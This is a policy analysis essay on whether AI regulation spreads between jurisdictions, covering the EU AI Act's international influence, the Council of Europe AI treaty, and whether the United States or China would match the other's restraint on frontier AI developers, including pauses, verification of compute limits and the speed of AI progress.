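These laws carry very different penalties. The EU can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover for a banned practice, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €700 million. The largest fine under the South Korean law is 30 million won, or about €21,000.

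### Two ways for European rules to spread

In the *de facto* Brussels effect, companies follow an EU rule in other markets even though no law there requires it. In the *de jure* Brussels effect, other governments write similar rules into their own law. According to Brookings, EU lawmakers cited the effect as a reason to pass the AI Act quickly.

Whether a company applies a rule worldwide depends on how much it would cost to make separate versions, as it did with tanker hulls. Suppose complying with an EU rule outside Europe would cost a company an extra €20 million a year. If a separate version for the rest of the world would cost €50 million because it needs its own training run, the company will apply the rule everywhere. If only the paperwork differs and a second set costs €1 million, it will comply only in Europe.

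Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively concluded that parts of the proposed AI Act were likely to lead companies to apply EU rules abroad and other governments to adopt similar ones. Europe had a large market, strict rules and capable regulators, and separate versions of a product would be expensive because compliance often required changes early in development. They expected the strongest effect on company practice in high-risk products, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. High-risk products made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market.

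Siegmann and Anderljung described four reasons why governments might copy the EU's AI Act. Other countries might think it well designed, or encounter its ideas in international negotiations. Copying it might be easy because their companies already complied, or the EU might reward them for it in trade deals. They thought China more likely to copy the Act than the United States, because China had borrowed from EU law before.

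### Company practice since 2022

The main forecast about company practice can't be tested yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. There is some evidence on general-purpose models, where Siegmann and Anderljung thought there might also be an effect.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports two opposing arguments about whether the EU AI Act will change what companies do outside Europe. One is that most of the Act's effects will stay in Europe, because companies can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to European customers. The other is that companies that sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the Act, will in practice follow its safety measures worldwide, because those measures apply to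 the model itself.

The second argument seems right about how the code works, but the code may not have changed very much. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish theirs. Most leading American developers signed the code in 2025, although Meta refused. Much of the code formalised commitments they had already made. The reports they must send to the AI Office are new, but companies can limit this kind of paperwork to Europe.

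*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs of EU law in AI companies' privacy policies. Companies still used terms from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, but only the French company Mistral mentioned the AI Act. This is weak evidence against a Brussels effect because the Act is mostly about safety and rights, so companies have little reason to discuss it in a privacy policy.

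Some companies reacted to European rules by keeping products out of Europe. Fritz and Giardini, who track digital policy for a Swiss foundation, note that Meta delayed its AI tools there over regulatory concerns and that Apple held back its own because of competition law. Both companies launched their tools in the EU in 2025, so they evidently considered the European market worth the effort.

### Have other countries copied the AI Act?

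Few countries have adopted laws like the EU's AI Act. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024, after industry had weakened some of its high-risk provisions. Peru has passed laws that echo the EU's. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but it belongs to the EU's single market and routinely takes on EU rules. Vietnam passed a law with risk categories in December 2025.

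South Korea's law uses the EU AI Act's language of risk and transparency but leaves out its heavy checks before a product goes on sale. Britain, Japan, Singapore and Australia chose lighter approaches. CEPA says these countries did not follow the Act more closely because it is complicated, the EU finished it before international discussions had settled, and it imposes large costs before a company has sold anything.

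National AI rules can be similar without being identical. Fritz and Giardini compared 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and classified 70 requirements by the OECD AI principle each one served. They found that governments give the principles different weight, use different requirements to pursue the same principle, and write the same requirement differently. For example, over 40 percent of the EU's requirements concern accountability and only 15 percent concern fairness, while more than 30 percent of China's concern fairness. Both restrict discrimination, but China also requires content moderation, whereas the EU requires human oversight.

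Fritz and Giardini's comparison of national AI rules is good evidence that no single template has taken over. It is less useful for judging whether followers copied a first mover, because their most detailed example, China, wrote its rules at about the same time as the EU. They also chose to compare requirements that implement the OECD principles, so every rulebook was bound to overlap with the others.

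In a more recent study, Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, as of 30 July 2026. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 have provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the 20 legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

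Even these figures probably overstate how far European rules have spread, because the sample includes the EU, France and Germany. Schwab and colleagues also measure which subjects governments cover, and governments may cover the same ones because they worry about the same incidents. About four in five of the regulators and other bodies in the study had mandates older than general-purpose AI, which suggests that most governments extended their existing systems instead of importing a European one.

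### Copying among American states

The clearest copying of AI laws has happened inside the United States. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the laws of California, New York and Illinois appear to have been deliberately designed as a set, with shared definitions and core duties. New York adds an oversight office to California's duty to publish safety practices, and Illinois adds independent audits.

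New York's legislature passed its AI bill in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul then had the New York bill rewritten to follow California's law more closely, and when she signed it, she said it built on California's framework. Without California's law, New York would probably still have had one, but in a different form. Lawmakers in both states had also learned from a stricter California bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

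The copies are not exact. A developer generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California but only 72 hours to report one to New York. Still, the states had strong reasons to keep their laws similar. They regulate the same few companies, which want uniform rules, and a state with a different law would be an easier target for the Trump administration. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the president's December 2025 order against state AI laws led Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow some of their AI laws. Colorado's law was the closest American counterpart to the EU's rules for high-risk AI.

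In June 2026, a Republican and a Democratic member of Congress published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would turn the three states' approach into federal law and override other state laws. American car standards spread the same way, but this requires a national legislature that can impose one state's approach on the rest.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center also thinks the American laws are moving towards the AI Act, though they resemble it less than this suggests. The centre mainly compares the federal draft with the Act's high-risk rules, but the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Research that Schwab and colleagues cite found that California's two central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in EU law. Even so, American states now have binding rules for frontier developers that are closer to Europe's than China's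 are, whereas Siegmann and Anderljung expected China's to be closer.

### How the EU's draft law affected a treaty

The Council of Europe set up a committee in September 2019 to study whether an AI treaty was feasible. In December 2021 the committee proposed sorting AI uses into low, high and unacceptable risk, and banning those in the last group. The European Commission had proposed much the same in April 2021, in its draft AI Act.

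A second committee began writing the treaty in 2022 and was supposed to finish a draft by 15 November 2023. The EU was still negotiating its own law at the time. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) called for the treaty to be fully consistent with existing and future EU law. It also called for a "disconnection clause", which would let EU members go on applying EU law among themselves.

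The talks slowed down while the Commission obtained a mandate to negotiate. In a statement published by CAIDP, a group of civil society organisations objected that AI companies were not pausing their work. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that the committee had cancelled the September session meant to endorse the final text, and that the treaty's timetable now matched the AI Act's. The committee approved the text in March 2024, four months after the original date for a draft.

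The larger dispute was over private companies. According to Euractiv, the United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a country chose to include its companies. Britain, Canada and Israel supported this, and the EU opposed it. The final text requires governments to address the risks from private companies, but lets them choose between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". The treaty excludes national security and most research on systems not yet available for use.

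Domestic politics helps explain the compromise, as in Putnam's two-level game. The EU could easily promise to bind companies because the AI Act already did. When it ratified the treaty, it declared that it would meet its obligations for private companies through the Act. Europe's early law did not make the same promise easier for the United States, which had no such law and would have needed one from Congress.

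The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed that day. If the EU had delayed the talks by another five months, the Biden administration would have left office, and the United States probably would not have signed.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified the treaty. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least four more countries have to ratify the treaty, including three members.

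Without the AI Act, there would probably still have been a treaty, perhaps a few months sooner. But the treaty might have left companies out altogether, because the EU would have had less reason to resist the American proposal and no law to implement a stronger one.

### International texts that did not follow a national law

An international text influenced how the first mover, the EU, defined AI. The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, almost two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and 47 governments have endorsed them. The first draft of the Act had its own definition of AI, based on a list of techniques, but the final law uses one based on the OECD's. The Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) says the Council of Europe treaty also takes its definition from the OECD.

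The G7 published its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, before EU negotiators agreed on the final AI Act that December. The original proposal for the Act had no special rules for general-purpose models, which were added later. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, probably prompted both the G7 code and the EU's added rules. EU officials took part in both sets of negotiations, so ideas may have passed in either direction.

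The AI summits did not result from a national law either. Britain hosted the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when it had no general AI law and did not plan to pass one soon. The United States, China and the EU signed the summit's declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Bletchley and Seoul summits led to a network of government testing institutes and to the *International AI Safety Report*.

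That agreement did not last. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and all EU members supported the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech and criticised European digital laws, while Britain objected that the statement included too little about national security. The US administration had just revoked its predecessor's AI safety order, so it would probably have refused even without European regulation to attack. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, notes that the Paris statement shares many of the AI Act's concerns without referring to it.

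In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. It approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. These bodies came about more because countries felt excluded than because of any country's law. A UN advisory group had found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven leading international initiatives on AI. Schwab and colleagues note that no African country helped negotiate the Council of Europe treaty.

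### Shared ideas and conflicting details

The strongest argument that early laws have helped is that they gave governments ideas to reuse. Schwab and colleagues trace general-purpose AI as a legal category to the AI Act. Regulating models by the computing power used to train them spread similarly. President Biden's reporting order of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, and South Korea uses it for the safety duties in its law.

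The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but falls below the threshold in California and South Korea. A treaty could settle on one number fairly easily, but it would be harder to agree on what developers above the threshold have to do, because national laws have much less in common on that question.

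Fritz and Giardini worry that such differences will split the AI market and defeat the laws' aims. After a serious incident, a company may have to send different reports to several authorities when it should be limiting the damage. Small companies suffer most because they can't spread the cost over many customers. But the early laws did not necessarily cause these differences. If the EU had waited, other governments might have written rules that differed just as much, or written none, leaving nothing to reconcile.

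Conflicting rules can also give companies a reason to want an agreement, as they did for shipowners facing Europe's carbon charge. But AI developers have so far mostly asked for a single American law. Fritz and Giardini want governments to make their different rules compatible instead of seeking one worldwide rulebook. They cite a joint document by American and Singaporean agencies that matches the two countries' voluntary AI frameworks part by part. This agreement was easy to reach because neither country had to change its rules, but it added no new restraint.

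Crum thinks the AI Act is more likely to have influence through this kind of mutual learning than through a Brussels effect. AI is too uncertain for one regulator to get the rules right the first time, and much of the Act sets out procedures whose details regulators can revise. In Crum's account, governments watch one another's experiments and borrow what works. American states have behaved somewhat like this, and so has the EU, which borrowed its definition of AI from the OECD.

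Governments can't learn much from a rule that isn't yet in force, however. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which delays the best evidence of what those duties cost and whether they prevent harm. Other governments may conclude from the delay that the duties are too expensive, although many had chosen lighter rules before the EU changed course. They could also conclude that the EU wrote the law before companies had the standards they needed to comply with it, a narrower problem that countries regulating later could avoid by agreeing on the standards first.

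## If the United States or China restrained its leading AI developers, would the other follow?

If either country placed burdensome restraints on its leading AI developers, the other probably would not follow. A country that paused its leading developers would give its main rival a chance to catch up or pull further ahead, and neither government has said it would turn down such a chance. Rules on testing and incident reports are easier to defend because they place little burden on developers, so it matters less whether the other country follows. They would also give the two governments something to exchange in the AI dialogue they set up in September 2026.

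### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost identical announcements from the White House and the Chinese State Council. Both describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", and neither quoted passage limits what developers may build. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

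The White House did not define what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reports that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Officials might therefore have to decide during an emergency whether to admit that one of their country's AI systems was out of control.

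American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within the two countries' regular trade consultations and planned the next exchange for November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). It is unclear whether the November exchange took place, because neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), nor the Reuters report of Bessent's comments the next day mentions it.

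Bessent also said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account includes only a general call from Xi to keep AI under human control. If Bessent's description is accurate, the agreement extends the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other major operations. It would affect how armed forces use AI but would not slow anyone's development of it.

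The United States and China blame different things for the lack of a stronger agreement. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry said in late September that it was ready to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). When a reporter asked in November about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive circles (Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026)).

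The United States rejects the kind of worldwide body that China says it wants, and China objects to the clubs the United States has been forming. A deal between the two avoids both objections, which may be why they have reached one.

### What produced the September agreement

National AI rules played little visible part in it. China and California already had laws in force, but the US federal government had only a voluntary framework for frontier models. Neither announcement contains a requirement taken from these rules.

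Public alarm is a better explanation for the timing. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in the weeks before the summit, an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks, and one of the company's senior safety researchers put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10 percent. Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic, and Sam Altman did the same at OpenAI. OpenAI then called for secure channels through which governments could share threats.

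Bargaining between the leaders explains why the agreement took the form of a promise to talk. Bessent had concentrated on the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Both governments wanted results to announce, and a promise to talk was easy to include. China's list of eight outcomes put AI alongside tariff cuts, cooperation against drugs and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo (Xinhua, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026).

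Without any national AI law, the agreement would probably have come at the same time and in much the same form. Laws may matter more to whether it works. A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of, and the American laws on incident reporting require frontier developers to report to state agencies, not to the federal government. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025. A federal reporting law would help the United States carry out its part of the agreement, as the 1983 banking law did before the Basel accord.

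### How quickly could a rival catch up?

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI governance researcher, lists the questions that matter here in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* (2023). Much depends on how far ahead the United States is and how much a rule would shrink that lead.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated around the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate compares released models, so it could be wrong about unreleased ones, and the gap may have changed since.

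The table shows how long a seven-month lead would last under different restraints. The percentages are invented. The second column assumes that the rival continues at full speed. The third assumes that the rival slows by half as much as the leader because it has less to copy.

| Effect of the rule on the leader | Lead lasts, if the rival is unaffected | Lead lasts, if the rival slows by half as much |
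|---|---|---|
| 1 percent slower | 58 years | 117 years |
| 10 percent slower | 6 years | 12 years |
| 50 percent slower | 14 months | 28 months |
| Complete pause | 7 months | 14 months |

The AI laws that American states have passed belong near the top of this table, but people who say that regulation would let China win the AI race are usually imagining something near the bottom.

Developers that are behind copy the leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff and training their own models on its models' answers, a practice called distillation. If a rule delayed the leader's releases but let its research continue, competitors would have less to copy and the leader would not slow down much. Such a rule could therefore widen the true lead while seeming to narrow it, whereas a rule on research would slow both countries.

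Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, thinks keeping a lead in AI is a poor reason to avoid regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Abiri argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears in months, and that either country makes both less safe when it removes its safeguards to get ahead.

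The same figures can support the opposite conclusion, because a narrow lead is easier to lose. Which conclusion is right depends on whether being first for a few months brings a lasting advantage. For most commercial uses it probably doesn't. It might if the leader's systems could take over AI research and improve themselves faster than a rival could copy them, which is when people most want restraint.

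American officials have been inconsistent about how close China is. Bessent said in September the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. In November he said China was trying to build its own chip industry but was "probably many years behind". If that is right, and chips remain the main constraint on frontier development, the United States has more room to slow down than his earlier remark suggests.

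A rule could also push developers abroad, but a frontier laboratory is hard to move because it needs enormous data centres and power supplies, and the US government controls exports of the chips. Companies that need less infrastructure can move more easily. Manus, a start-up founded in China that builds AI agents on other companies' models, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. It had reasons other than safety rules, including access to American investors and models. A government worried about relocation could apply its rule to anyone who sells in its market.

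### Light rules

The easiest rules to defend as a first move are those that require developers to publish safety policies, test models before release and report serious incidents. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this case in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. The safety laws then under discussion, he estimated, might add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, which would reduce the American advantage to about 9.9 times. He thought this effect was too small to matter and might not even be negative, since better security makes a model harder to steal.

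If a government's tests delayed a release by a month, the developer would lose a month of sales, however little the tests themselves cost. But the delay wouldn't accumulate. Releasing every model a month late would shrink the lead of the leader's released models by one month in total, however many years the tests continued. By contrast, a rule that slowed the leader's research by 10 percent would set it back by more than a month every year.

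Chinese officials and analysts often say that safety rules help development. Ding Xuexiang, then a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Brian Tse, founder of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, argued in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025) that Americans are wrong to assume China doesn't care about AI safety. He noted that Chinese authorities had recently removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, and that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years.

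Much of this enforcement concerns fraud, labelling and political content, so it is weaker evidence of how China would treat a dangerous frontier model. It does undermine the claim that any American rule would leave only American companies regulated.

An American law might also remove a Chinese complaint. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now writes about AI, said at a meeting in Paris in February 2025 that the big American companies' lack of transparency makes people nervous. The CCTV post similarly called on Washington to prove that its rules bind American companies. A federal transparency law would address both complaints. Beijing could then raise another objection, most likely to American chip controls, which it resents more. But a light rule would test whether China's position changes, and if it didn't, the United States would have lost almost nothing and would still have the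 rule's benefits at home.

China has more reason to use the results of such a law than to copy it. If American testers publish a method for detecting whether a model can help build a biological weapon, Chinese testers can adopt it whatever their government thinks of American law. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices depends on each country having practices to share.

### Pauses and limits on computing power

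The arguments for light rules don't apply to a pause. A leader that pauses loses its whole lead within months if its rival keeps going, and the rival has strong reasons to keep going. ABC News quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University as saying that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as valuable in global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

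Military uses make mutual restraint harder. Bessent says that keeping the technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks. A government that believes this will not pause its own laboratories first. It might pause commercial development and exempt its armed forces, but its rival would see only a partial pause and couldn't be sure whether the best researchers had stopped or were doing military work.

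The rival may also misread the restraint. If the United States paused while ahead and asked China to do the same, Chinese officials could see it as an attempt to keep their country in second place. If the pause followed a drop in AI companies' share prices or a shortage of electricity, they could conclude that American companies were in trouble and that China should speed up. They could also suspect that American research was continuing in secret, as Soviet officials suspected when Nixon gave up biological weapons.

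Verification would help with the last of these suspicions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that advanced chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training, and that developers keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would then check the snapshots from a random sample of chips against the records.

Inspectors may need to check only a small random sample of chips to detect a violation. In a made-up example, a country has registered 100,000 advanced chips, and a developer secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. However, better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If the same run needed only a third as many chips a year later, checking 300 chips would give inspectors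 a 63 percent chance, and after another such year, 28 percent. They would then have to check about 2,700 chips to restore the 95 percent chance.

Sampling also can't detect anything in an undeclared data centre. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city and give off heat that satellites can detect. Smaller ones are easier to hide, and research into better methods may need relatively few chips. Inspectors could therefore verify a limit on the largest training runs much more easily than a halt to research. Neither country has agreed to inspections for either purpose.

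Light rules need less verification. Anyone can see whether a company has published its safety policy. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, and more easily if anyone can download it. Unreported incidents are harder to detect, but a country that hides one gains much less than a country that secretly trains a superior model.

A restraint that set a country back in AI would probably have to be short and conditional to have any chance of being matched. An unlimited American pause, for example, would give China a reason to wait. Suppose the United States instead announced a three-month pause on the largest training runs and offered to extend it if China also paused and accepted monitoring. If China ignored the offer, a seven-month American lead would fall to four months. That is a substantial loss for an offer that might fail, but the United States would still be ahead, and the offer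 would test the claim that China won't pause.

### If China moved first

China has already gone first, in a way, and the United States did not follow, though Americans usually discuss this question as if only their own country could go first. Three years after Beijing began requiring companies to assess and register public chatbots, Trump told CBS that China had no comparable restrictions. A country can't follow a rival's example if it doesn't recognise it as one. China wrote its rules for its own purposes, and the content controls among them would be unconstitutional in the United States.

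China could choose a restraint that the US government would notice, such as barring developers from publishing the weights of any model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks. Bessent has complained about the danger of such releases. The ban would be a real sacrifice, because many Chinese developers win users abroad by offering their models as free downloads.

The United States might still discount Chinese restraint. A country with too few advanced chips gives up less by limiting large training runs than a country with plenty, so American officials could say that China was presenting a shortage as a choice. The Reagan administration dismissed the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests in much the same way.

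A Chinese pause would make it safer for the United States to slow down, because no one else would be close behind. American leaders could do so if their main fear is losing to China. But Trump has said that "whoever wins with AI wins", and a government that thinks this way might use the extra time to get further ahead.

### Can an agreement arrive in time?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

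The table applies this rate to the gaps between earlier first moves and the agreements that followed them.

| First move and later agreement | Gap | Doublings at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's offer on nuclear tests and the 1963 treaty | 2 months | Less than 1 |
| US double-hull law and the MARPOL amendments | 19 months | 5 |
| Nixon's renunciation and the Biological Weapons Convention | 29 months | 8 |
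| US bank capital law and the Basel accord | 4 years | 13 |
| Spray-can bans and the Montreal Protocol | 9½ years | 32 |
| US foreign bribery ban and the OECD convention | 20 years | 67 |

Even the 19 months of the double-hull case would be slow for AI. In that time, models that could handle one day's work would progress to tasks that take a person about 39 working days. Extending the trend to the bottom of the table would be absurd, since it would mean 67 doublings. METR also measures mostly software tasks, and a model can get much better at these without becoming more dangerous to the same degree. But if the trend lasts even two more years, an agreement that took as long as the Basel accord would apply to very different models from those that existed when negotiations began.

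This delay is a serious problem for anyone who supports a national rule mainly as a first step to a treaty. It is a weaker argument for waiting, because negotiations without a first mover also take years, and a national rule would provide at least some protection in the meantime. The delay is a stronger objection to rules that are useful only if others join soon, such as a pause, than to rules worth having anyway.

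Fast progress also makes the lead more important. If both countries' models improve at METR's rate, a seven-month lead means the leader's models can handle tasks nearly four times as long as the follower's. If the leader paused for three months and the follower didn't, the leader's models could handle tasks just over twice as long.

Governments can move faster if they don't insist on a treaty. Bush and Gorbachev announced matching withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons within eight days of each other in 1991, and both could act without waiting for legislatures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami and could announce something similar there. But such promises usually come without inspections, and the next leader can drop them. Even a simple promise can also take a long time to carry out. In the seven weeks after the United States and China announced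 the incident channel, they published nothing about who would answer a call. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would have grown by about 40 percent over those weeks.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The slowdowns that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in September offer an early test. If Chinese developers close the gap unusually quickly over the next year, that would support the fear of being overtaken. If they slow down too, they were probably relying on American models more than they claim. If some of them announce similar precautions and cite the American ones, setting an example matters more than the sceptics think. The new American limits on renting chips abroad could also slow Chinese developers, which will make the results hard to interpret. The slowdowns are voluntary, and Beijing may take a binding law more seriously.

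Light rules are easier to judge because researchers can check whether the companies that California's law covers release models later than before or spend noticeably more on compliance. If a delay of one month grew to six, Alexander's estimate of the burden would look much too low.

If Congress passes an AI law, China's response will help show whether its complaint about American hypocrisy was sincere. If it was, China would offer something in return, such as sharing its own test results, but if it was only a bargaining tactic, China would move on to chips or Taiwan without acknowledging the change.

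The incident channel could provide the most persuasive evidence if a government used it to report a serious failure in its own country's system before the other side found out. Such a report is risky, so the rival would have some reason to believe that government's later promises to make larger sacrifices. Complaints about the other side's models would not have this effect, because the government making them gives up nothing. For a pause, the equivalent would be letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, much as the Soviet Union let American scientists monitor its main nuclear test site in 1986.
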